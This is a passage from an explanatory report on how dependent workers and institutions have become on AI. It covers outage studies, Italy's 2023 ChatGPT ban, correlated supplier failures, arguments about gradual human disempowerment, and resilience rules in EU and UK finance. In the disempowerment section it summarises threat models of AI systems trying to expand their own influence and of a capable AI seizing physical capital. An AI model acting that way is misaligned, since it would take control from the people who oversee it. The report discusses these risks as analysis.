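Wu suggests that an outage delays programs in final testing on the same day, and programs at an earlier stage two days later. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, but the confidence interval runs from almost no change to a 31% fall. The outage may therefore have postponed most of this work without preventing it. The same operators' total releases, mostly of programs unrelated to trading, stayed close to normal, so a general slowdown in their work does not explain the drop.

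Meanwhile, the programs already running kept trading. Trades that exploit price differences ran at 99% of their usual rate during outages, with a confidence interval of 96% to 102%. This is unsurprising, since a trading program has to act within milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to answer. But liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in exchange for discounted collateral, fell to between 22% and 51% of their usual level, depending on the comparison. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outage began. Wu does not explain the shortfall.

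The ledger does not show who uses AI, so the drop in releases averages people who lost a tool with people who never had it. The drop among AI users was probably larger.

Wu's results separate two uses of AI that surveys usually combine. A staff rota that AI drafted last week is still usable during an outage, while a chatbot that answers customers stops at once. People can also keep some of the benefit of AI when they lose access to it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. They had apparently learned from its suggestions rather than losing skills by relying on it.

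### Four days without language models

An outage catches people by surprise and usually ends before they have changed how they work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a longer, planned absence. The researchers recruited 11 people in South Korea who used language models often and scored high on a questionnaire about dependence on them, then excluded one who did not follow the rules. The remaining ten were six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

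The participants avoided language models for four working days in a row, using blocking software if they needed it. They wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a language model, and each gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

Most described the four days as uncomfortable and slow. Participants had forgotten how long tasks took without AI, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Choosing keywords for an ordinary web search felt like too much effort. Asking another person felt like imposing on them, though two who did ask found people more helpful than AI. Some lowered their standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct every English email to her professor decided that her English did not have to be perfect.

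Others put work off until the study was over, which is easy to do for four days but would not work for four months. One undergraduate said that she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The people who would have struggled most without AI may therefore have chosen not to take part.

Going without AI also had benefits. Participants understood their work better when they had to build the argument themselves, and they felt the results were more their own. Because they had time for fewer tasks, they also had to decide which skills mattered to them. The graduate student concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, and did not need to learn to code without AI.

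All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties people had without AI mainly as signs that they had reorganised their work around instant help, and warn against treating those difficulties as proof of lost skill. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody measured what the participants produced or how well they had worked before they had AI. The participants were also chosen for their heavy use, so they cannot represent workers in general. The diaries are most useful for showing how people cope without AI, by delaying or simplifying tasks, working longer and asking each other for help.

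### Italy without ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Two studies used the ban to measure how losing ChatGPT affected programmers, and their results conflict.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub in the four days before and after the ChatGPT ban began. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, although programmers resolved fewer of the problems logged in their projects. Less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT.

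Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 GitHub users for longer, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and compared those in Italy with those in France and Portugal. They counted new projects, saved changes to code and requests to merge those changes, and found that this output fell by 6.4% when Italians lost ChatGPT. Their uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, reviews and discussions of other people's code rose by 9.6%. In this study, less experienced programmers gained the most output from having ChatGPT, which contradicts the earlier result.

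The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Someone can finish work already in progress during the first four days of a ban and run into trouble later, when starting the next piece of work. But the studies also differ in other ways, so they do not establish that the loss grew with time.

The 6.4% fall is an average over everyone, including people who had never tried ChatGPT. If a fifth of the Italian programmers were using it and the ban affected only them, their output fell by an average of 32%. Some users may have reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection or switched to another tool, though Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and think it made little difference.

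Neither result is a good guide to what a ban would do today. In April 2023, ChatGPT was four months old, and programmers using it had to copy code to and from a chat window. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can now write and test whole changes. More importantly, few people could have lost a professional skill in four months. Italy's programmers mostly lost the extra output that ChatGPT had given them. A ban after years of heavy use would also expose any decline in their skills.

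### Losing a supplier for longer

A customer can lose access to an AI supplier for months if the two fall out or a government forbids the purchase. But the customer may still find another company willing to accept its terms. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* recounts that OpenAI agreed to let US defence networks use its models after Anthropic had reportedly turned down similar military uses. A country cut off from foreign services could run open-weight models if it had enough computers.

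These cases therefore test dependence on a supplier. In the invented office, changing supplier is far less disruptive than losing AI altogether. A forced change could be more disruptive than a planned one, because the office would not choose the date and could lose its stored conversations. A smooth switch to another supplier would show almost nothing about whether the office's writers could still work without AI, because testing that would require people to take over the AI's work.

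### Why failures coincide

A second AI supplier helps only if the two do not fail together. Suppose the office keeps one for emergencies, and each supplier is down for 1% of a 2,000-hour working year, or 20 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 1% of 1% of the year, or 12 minutes.

Now suppose that both suppliers rent their computers from the same cloud company, and that its failures cause a quarter of each supplier's downtime. Each supplier is still down for 20 hours a year, but for five of those hours the other one is always down too.

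| Suppliers the office can use | Hours without any AI, independent suppliers | Hours without any AI, shared cloud |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Two | 12 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |
| Three | 7 seconds | 5 hours |

If the suppliers share a cloud, adding a third saves the office only seven minutes a year. The office might not know in advance that they share one, because its contracts are with the AI companies. Even competitors can depend on the same data centers, as Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceXAI shows.

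The effect on a whole trade is worse, because fallbacks are shared as well. Imagine 100 offices that each lose AI for 20 hours a year, and an agency with enough spare writers to cover five of them at a time. If each office has its own independent supplier, more than five are down together for only about one hour a year, and the agency can cover almost everything. If all 100 use the same supplier, they all lose AI during the same 20 hours. The agency covers five offices and the other 95 wait, so the trade loses 1,900 office-hours of work, compared with about one if the suppliers were independent. An average office has the same number of outages in both cases, so no single office could detect the danger from its own records.

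Real outages often start at a company the user has never dealt with. On 23 July 2026, some users had trouble with ChatGPT and other OpenAI services for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced this to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. After a first recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attacks disrupted traffic again. In Wu's register, cloud companies and similar suppliers caused 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause. That percentage is uncertain because 95% of the AI companies' status reports don't include a cause.

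An outage at one supplier can also overload a separate one. If one has 60% of users and another has 30%, and half of the larger one's users switch during an outage, the smaller one's load doubles. A fallback that works on an ordinary day may therefore fail when many people need it at once. Tom's Guide suggests that Claude failed partly because of a rush of new users after people abandoned ChatGPT in protest at the defence agreement. Overload accounts for another 19% of the stated causes in Wu's register.

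### The computer outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit email, banking and air travel. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a worldwide Microsoft outage, delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and a nationwide halt to US flight departures that lasted more than four hours, the longest in 25 years. These were not AI outages and should not count as evidence of dependence on AI.

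The organisations blamed the outages on routine work and software faults. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But AI played an indirect part in at least one failure. It had helped researchers find security flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the urgent repairs for an outage at the National Security Agency.

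Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down along with Outlook and Teams. If someone got nothing done that day, the cause could just as easily have been the loss of email as the loss of AI. To measure dependence on AI, researchers need a case in which only the AI fails, as on 3 September. A general outage does show that fallbacks can fail too, because an office that plans to replace its AI with agency writers needs email to send them the work.

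### From a short absence to a long one

Taking AI away briefly can make dependence look worse than it is, because people have no time to practise, change their deadlines or hire anyone. The Korean participants who struggled with web searches would probably have got used to them again within weeks.

A short period without AI can also hide much of the effect, because people are still using work they finished earlier. Suppose a trading firm's programs go out of date at a rate of 2% a day, and new releases normally replace them. Without AI, its programmers release a third fewer programs. After one day, the firm has less than 1% fewer working programs than usual, which nobody would notice. After 30 days it has 15% fewer, and after 100 days 29% fewer, even if its programmers are just as skilled as on the first day.

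Multiplying the output lost in one day without AI by 365 could greatly overstate or understate the loss over a year. The weekly trend in output while AI remains unavailable is more informative. If output recovers, people are adapting or relearning skills. If it keeps falling, they are running out of work they had already finished, or the tasks they postponed can no longer wait.

Short absences of AI reveal more about which work stops immediately and which fallbacks fail than about how long people need to rebuild their skills. A company that kept Grok as its backup for Claude learned on 3 September that the two could fail within minutes of each other, but the outage was too short for its staff to start retraining.

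## Whether dependence on AI could become permanent

Italy went without ChatGPT for only four weeks. No society has tried to give up AI after depending on it for decades, so whether one could is still debated.

People will probably always depend on electricity, but voters and regulators still have a say in how companies supply it. The serious worry about AI is that people could permanently lose this kind of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to restore it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous.

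### The argument in steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. The steps below roughly follow their argument, except for the sixth, which this report adds to show the role of dependence.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
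2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation.
3. AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles, and firms and states that hold back will lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people. Where they already gain by harming people, AI will help them do it more effectively.
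5. Each loss of influence will make the next one easier, because money buys political power, governments shape culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend.
6. Meanwhile, people will lose the ability to do the work themselves, so they will no longer be able to force a change by threatening to switch AI off.
7. People will therefore lose their influence and be unable to get it back.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may one day need AI in order to take part in culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions delegate decisions to save time, people's own abilities atrophy, and nobody can then contest the decisions. An institution could break that chain by keeping some staff who can still do the work.

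### Why institutions need people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. A café has a reason to make coffee people like because its customers have money to spend, and most of them have that money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, a smaller share of income would go to people, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

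Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Human police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Because these governments rely less on taxing their citizens, they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

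Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep repeating such a belief to one another, and to people, however much harm it did.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live better than they do now but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in where the economy is going. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

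Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but their economic security depends entirely on the state continuing to serve them when it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

The third step, in which AI replaces people in most roles, might not happen. Even if AI were better at everything, people might still earn a living from the work where its advantage was smallest, a principle economists call comparative advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who accepts this for the short term but expects AI eventually to become so effective and cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects workers.

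People could also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams produce more but their work reflects people's values less well, competition could make such work more common even while every team still includes humans.

### Losing the threat to stop

Suppose a government uses AI to assess disability benefits, and the system wrongly refuses claims worth £2 billion a year. At first, the government could go back to human caseworkers for an extra £1 billion a year. Its threat to do so is believable, so the supplier has a good reason to fix the system.

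Twenty years later, the caseworkers have retired and the rules have become too complicated for anyone to apply by hand. Going back would now cost £10 billion a year. The supplier knows that the government would rather put up with the errors, so threatening to go back no longer works.

A government that depends on AI in general could still threaten to move to a rival supplier. It loses only the last resort of doing without AI, which matters if every supplier's system makes the same errors or if the suppliers act together.

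For now, AI companies also depend on the public for customers, engineers, electricity and permission to build data centres, so people can put pressure on them without giving up AI altogether. People's loss of influence could be permanent only if the companies or their AI systems stopped needing the public for most of these things.

### Three related scenarios

Kulveit and colleagues build on several earlier accounts, including "What failure looks like" (2019), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make institutions better at getting what they can measure. A hospital that rewards short waiting lists, for example, might end up with an AI system that discourages sick people from joining them. Christiano also thought that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence. That danger comes from the AI itself, whereas Kulveit and colleagues'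 argument would hold even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a scenario they called a "production web," in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they are faster than other companies. Once these companies can together supply everything they need, none of them needs human workers or customers, and there is no single person or company to hold responsible for the result.

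In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. That figure is a personal judgement, and the argument that this could happen does not show that it is that likely.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up and cross critical thresholds. Manipulation, security failures and economic disruption might weaken a society until one more shock brings it down, so a gradual process could end abruptly. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, institutions may keep running very efficiently without serving people.

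### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide toward catastrophe with little opposition, although new technology has often provoked resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, among other demands. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the loom-breakers were.

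Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and are likely to adopt AI in different ways. Fear of very powerful AI could also lead people to restrict or redirect it before anyone builds it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation but expect AI to weaken both, because governments could use it to predict unrest and countries that limited AI would fall behind. Jedlička is right that they do little to show that resistance would come too late or fail everywhere.

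The historical cases are only partly reassuring, because Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Dependence could also create opponents of change. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who would defend the system because they work for AI companies or the firms that serve them. In the invented office, the eight writers who can no longer meet their target without AI might well vote against a ban, even if they dislike what AI has done to their trade.

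Jedlička's critique makes permanent disempowerment look less certain, but Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and that people could still lose control of AI permanently.

### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a new AI capability changes society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adjust. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to influence the outcome. They expect AI to be as important as other powerful general-purpose technologies, but to affect society gradually even if its capabilities advance quickly.

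Surveys of AI use in 2026 mostly support Kapoor and Narayanan, because most use at work is still light. AI's capabilities have grown much faster than its use. AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and in May the two accepted, in a piece written with colleagues, that evidence was mounting of AI agents working for very long periods with little or no human help. Kapoor and Narayanan's theory predicts a wide gap between what AI can do and how much people use it.

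But the gap can close quickly when a supplier removes an obstacle. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Their use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

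The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that the speed of AI progress is strictly limited. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

The speed of adoption is only weak evidence of whether dependence on AI could become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, so slow adoption does not refute their argument. Slow adoption gives institutions more time to adapt, but people's skills can also fade during that time without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the cost. An institution that is this slow to modernise might be just as slow to stop using AI.

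Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they do not promise that institutions will adapt. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they recommend investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also concede that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this requires. It had not yet taken concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Their evidence that there is time to act is therefore stronger than their evidence that governments will use that time.

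### Whether people could live as owners and voters

People might keep control without working if they owned the companies that use AI and could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to people who lose their jobs. Taxes on AI might do less damage than taxes on people, since an AI system may not choose leisure over work when its pay falls.

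In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) accepts that people could live off their capital but doubts that owning it would keep them in charge. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Millidge compares these capital owners to England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Suppose ordinary savers hold half of a country's wealth and earn 10% a year, while the country's total wealth grows by 20% a year because the owners of new AI companies earn much more. After 20 years, the savers are nearly seven times richer but have far less economic power, because their share of the wealth has fallen from 50% to about 9%. That power has passed to other people, not to AI, so the example shows a danger of inequality rather than the disempowerment of everyone. People who own nothing would not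 share in the gains unless the government gave them something.

Property also has value only while those with power respect it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI might seize all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, even zero. The paper's policy analysis assumes that this does not happen, and no tax or share scheme would help if it did.

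*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, compares a state funded by AI companies to one funded by oil. It urges governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Many Saudis are well off but have little political power, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

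Norway shows that natural wealth need not destroy democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. However, most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, so their government has always depended on them.

People could also keep their votes and be outnumbered. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible future in which robots become legal persons, do most of the work and eventually form a majority of the electorate. Human voters could prevent this by refusing to give AI the vote, but only while they were still the majority.

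### Whether dependence is ordinary specialisation

Hardly anyone in a large city could grow enough food to live on, and few people worry about this. If AI is reliable and does what people want, then for many uses, depending on it is probably no worse than depending on farmers. An office that buys first drafts from several competing AI suppliers is not obviously in more danger than a restaurant that buys its vegetables.

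A city that cannot feed itself can rely on other people who know how to farm. But if AI takes over a whole trade and nobody learns it any more, that knowledge may not survive anywhere. People who specialise also depend on each other, since farmers need the city's money, machines and doctors. A city would be in a much weaker position if its farmers needed nothing from it.

Reliable results can hide a firm's loss of expertise. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns firms against assuming that AI has replaced their employees' judgement and understanding just because it can produce similar work. A client may be happy with a contract written by AI, but the firm still needs someone who can tell when a contract isn't good enough.

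It is also unclear what it means for AI to do what people want. If every company's AI faithfully followed instructions to lobby for weaker pollution rules, the public would end up with dirtier air. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system obey its user is not enough. Dependence on AI is harmless specialisation only if people can also notice when the overall result is bad and do something about it.

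### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about the strength of balancing feedback, here people's resistance to losing influence. As people lose influence, they have more reason to resist but less power to do so. In an invented model of this, people's influence, *I*, starts at 1. Each year, competition takes away a fixed amount and resistance restores *k* × *I* × (1 − *I*), where *k* is how effective resistance is. Resistance therefore restores little both when people have lost little influence and when they have little left.

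| Influence lost each year | Effectiveness of resistance (*k*) | Influence settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.096 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.11 | 0.4 | 0 | none |
| 0.064 | 0.25 | 0 | none |

If the yearly loss is 0.064 and *k*, which measures how effectively people resist, is 0.4, people lose a fifth of their influence and then lose no more. If dependence means people can no longer threaten to switch AI off, *k* might fall to 0.25. People would then lose all their influence, even with the same yearly loss.

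If the decline in influence paused, resistance might still not have stopped it permanently. With a yearly loss of 0.11, influence falls by 0.40 in the first ten years and by only 0.11 in the next ten, but it still reaches zero in year 40. A reader might side with Jedlička after seeing only the second decade, or with Kulveit and colleagues after seeing only the first.

The two sides also disagree about whether people would keep their property and votes once their work no longer mattered. Pensioners are an encouraging case, since they do little paid work but in many democracies keep their property and have great political influence. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the police and officials who enforce their rights have parents of their own. No country has tested whether those rights would last if hardly anyone's work were needed.

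Finally, it is uncertain whether people could use AI to rebuild the skills they had lost by relying on it. In Park and colleagues' equations, people can relearn within years, but this leaves out the need for teachers. AI could do the teaching if a society gave it up gradually, because it would still be available while people learned. The evidence that AI teaches well is modest so far, since even the tutoring chatbot in the Turkish trial did not improve exam results.

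An AI tutor would be no help after a sudden and total loss of AI. If people wanted to give up AI because they no longer trusted it, they would need an independent way to check what it taught them. Somebody would also have to pay them to practise work that AI could still do for less.

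## Keeping the ability to work without AI

Keeping a skill in use is usually easier than rebuilding it after everyone has lost it. The invented office could keep using AI every day and still make withdrawal easier by giving its writers regular practice, rehearsing for outages and making it simpler to change supplier. Airlines, universities and banks already do some of these things, though mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

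### Regular practice

Suppose each of the office's eight writers drafts without AI for four hours a week. A writer in good practice finishes one document in that time, compared with almost two with AI, so the office produces about seven fewer documents a week. At £35 each, that costs about £12,700 a year, but the writers keep a skill that would otherwise fade.

Aviation has been trying to preserve manual skills the longest. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, after flight data showed more manual handling errors. This was only advice, and three years later the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to include hand-flown exercises, such as slow flight and stall recovery, in simulator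 training. The airlines pay for the simulator time and presumably pass some of the cost on to passengers.

Nobody properly measured pilots' skills before and after the guidance, so its effect is hard to judge. But there is good evidence that recent practice matters. Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly chosen airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner and Schooler found that pilots could still control the plane by hand but lost track of the flight, which suggests that people retain only the skills they practise. Writing standard letters without AI once a week would therefore probably not keep office staff able to judge a difficult contract.

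Schools can make students practise working without a tool by testing them without it. In England, pupils take one of the three papers in the main mathematics exam at 16 without a calculator. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has divided its assessments into supervised ones, where teachers can forbid AI, and open ones, where students may generally use it. The university pays for the rooms and supervisors, though students' future employers also benefit.

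Unaided tests can also help people learn. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who studied a passage once and then tried three times to recall it remembered 61% of it a week later. Students who studied it four times remembered 40%. However, a test at the end of a course does not guarantee that students practice during it. In the Turkish trial, an unaided exam in every session did not stop students from copying the chatbot's answers.

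Hospitals and software companies have published very little about scheduled work without AI. The four Polish centres came close to testing this, because their doctors did 47% of the later colonoscopies without AI. If the disputed fall in their detection rate was real, that much practice did not prevent it. Park and colleagues found in simulations that compulsory practice on a fifth of tasks slowed the loss of skill but did not stop it. To get a clearer answer, a hospital could randomly assign some doctors to regular unaided sessions with feedback and compare their results with other doctors' a year later.

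### Written procedures, spare staff and drills

Practice keeps individuals capable, but an organisation also needs to know who does what when AI fails. Hospitals have faced the same problem when electronic patient records fail. US federal safety guides recommend that hospitals keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours and hold at least one unannounced drill a year.

A written fallback procedure is not enough to keep work going when a system fails. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) examined 76 patient-safety reports from times when hospital computer systems were down. In about 46% of them, staff had no fallback procedure or did not follow it. Only about 28% described a procedure that worked. People are more likely to file a report when something goes wrong, so the true success rate is probably higher.

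*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a more drastic remedy that Google used for Chubby, a service that helps its other programs coordinate. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built programs that could not work without it, and when it did fail, those programs failed too. Google's engineers therefore began shutting Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had been significantly more reliable than promised. Teams thus learned early which programs depended on it, at a time when engineers were ready to restore it.

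The office could do the same by blocking access to AI for a day. It normally produces 30 documents a day and would manage about 12 without AI, so it would produce 18 fewer documents, at a cost of £630. The drill would show whether staff could find the templates, whether the agency answered the phone and which clients could not wait. A day is too short to rebuild anyone's skills, so drills cannot replace regular practice.

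The second firm's two extra writers cost £60,000 a year, nearly five times as much as weekly practice would cost the office. But they would let the firm produce more from the first day without AI. Because the firm refills its junior posts, it also trains new people whom the whole trade can later employ, which practice among existing staff would not do.

### Several suppliers and local models

Having a second supplier makes it easier to leave the first. The office could add one for £3,840 a year, the same as it pays now, and test its tool on real work every few months. It would have to keep instructions and templates in a form that both tools could use.

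Two contracts may give little protection, though. If both suppliers run on the same cloud, a failure there stops both. In the earlier example, this raised the time without any AI from 12 minutes a year to more than five hours. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications people use. Two applications may use the same model, or different models that run in the same data centre. Some companies also sell several layers together and set prices or conditions that discourage customers from combining them with a rival's products.

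Some firms pay to avoid depending on a single provider. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, describes how the payments company Form3 runs its services on several clouds. Form3 has an interest in praising this design, but the design does address the right problem. But a bank that uses only Form3 still depends on a single company, however many clouds Form3 uses.

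An open-weight model on the office's own computer would keep working through an outage at any supplier or cloud provider. The largest models need more computing power than a small office is likely to own, but the Financial Stability Board notes that smaller ones need much less. If a suitable computer cost £9,000 and lasted three years, the office would pay £3,000 a year for it, and would also need someone who could maintain it. The smaller model would probably write worse drafts, but that matters less during an outage.

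The table compares these measures in three situations.

| Measure | One supplier fails | A shared cloud fails | AI is banned, or people stop trusting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier on the same cloud | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |
| Second supplier on another cloud | Helps | Helps | Does not help |
| Open-weight model on the office's computer | Helps | Helps | Does not help |
| Writers who practise without AI | Helps | Helps | Helps |

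Of these measures, only practice reduces dependence on AI in general. The reduction is partial, because eight skilled writers working without AI would produce 80 documents a week instead of 150. The other measures replace one AI system with another, which can deepen dependence over time.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules in Europe already deal with dependence on technology suppliers. None has a separate category for generative AI suppliers, but all three can apply to them.

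| Rules | Main requirement | In effect from | Whether they reach AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must have tested plans for leaving important technology suppliers | 17 January 2025 | Yes, when a financial firm buys AI as a digital service |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates must manage risks to critical services | 1 January 2025, with the first designations on 13 July 2026 | Only through designated suppliers |
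| EU Data Act, switching rules | Cloud suppliers must let customers leave with their data | 12 September 2025 | Probably most AI that customers use through the cloud |

Under DORA, a bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, it must also document, test and review an exit plan. The contract must require the old supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves the work to another supplier or brings it in-house. The in-house replacement can be another AI system, so a bank could comply fully without employing anyone who can do the work by hand.

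DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of the most important suppliers. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company providing cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a technology supplier, a definition broad enough to include an AI developer. The authorities choose the critical ones partly from the banks' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing AI models. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the oversight staff at about 30 people. They can inspect the suppliers, which pay fees to cover the cost.

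Britain has moved more slowly. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations in July 2026: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Regulators can gather information from the nine companies, assess their resilience and enforce rules, but only for services critical to finance. They have not decided how to recover the cost of this oversight, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

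In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. None of the first nine providers designated is a stand-alone AI developer. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as expecting that the government may one day need to designate specific AI firms. New reporting rules from 18 March 2027 should give regulators better information for deciding which firms to designate.

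British banks must also decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. A bank that uses AI to approve payments, for example, must plan for losing that AI. Its backup may be people, another supplier or both.

The Data Act applies to customers in every industry. A supplier can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Customers can take the data they put in and the data their use produced, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The office could therefore probably take its stored conversations, but not the model trained to answer in its preferred style. Suppliers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and nothing from 12 January 2027. The details could change,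 because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for some custom-made services and smaller suppliers.

Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind work. From 1993, American businesses could change telephone company without giving up their toll-free numbers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then reduced its profit margins on contracts that included toll-free services, which suggests it had been charging captive customers more. But a toll-free number works the same way with any telephone company, whereas a new AI model needs testing, so the office would still lose £2,400 of staff time by moving, even if its old supplier charged nothing.

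It is too early to judge whether DORA or the UK regime has made outages less damaging. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test, which examines how firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks. Because the test covers attacks that use AI, it will not show how well a bank would cope with losing its own AI tools.

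### What regulators measure, and what they could add

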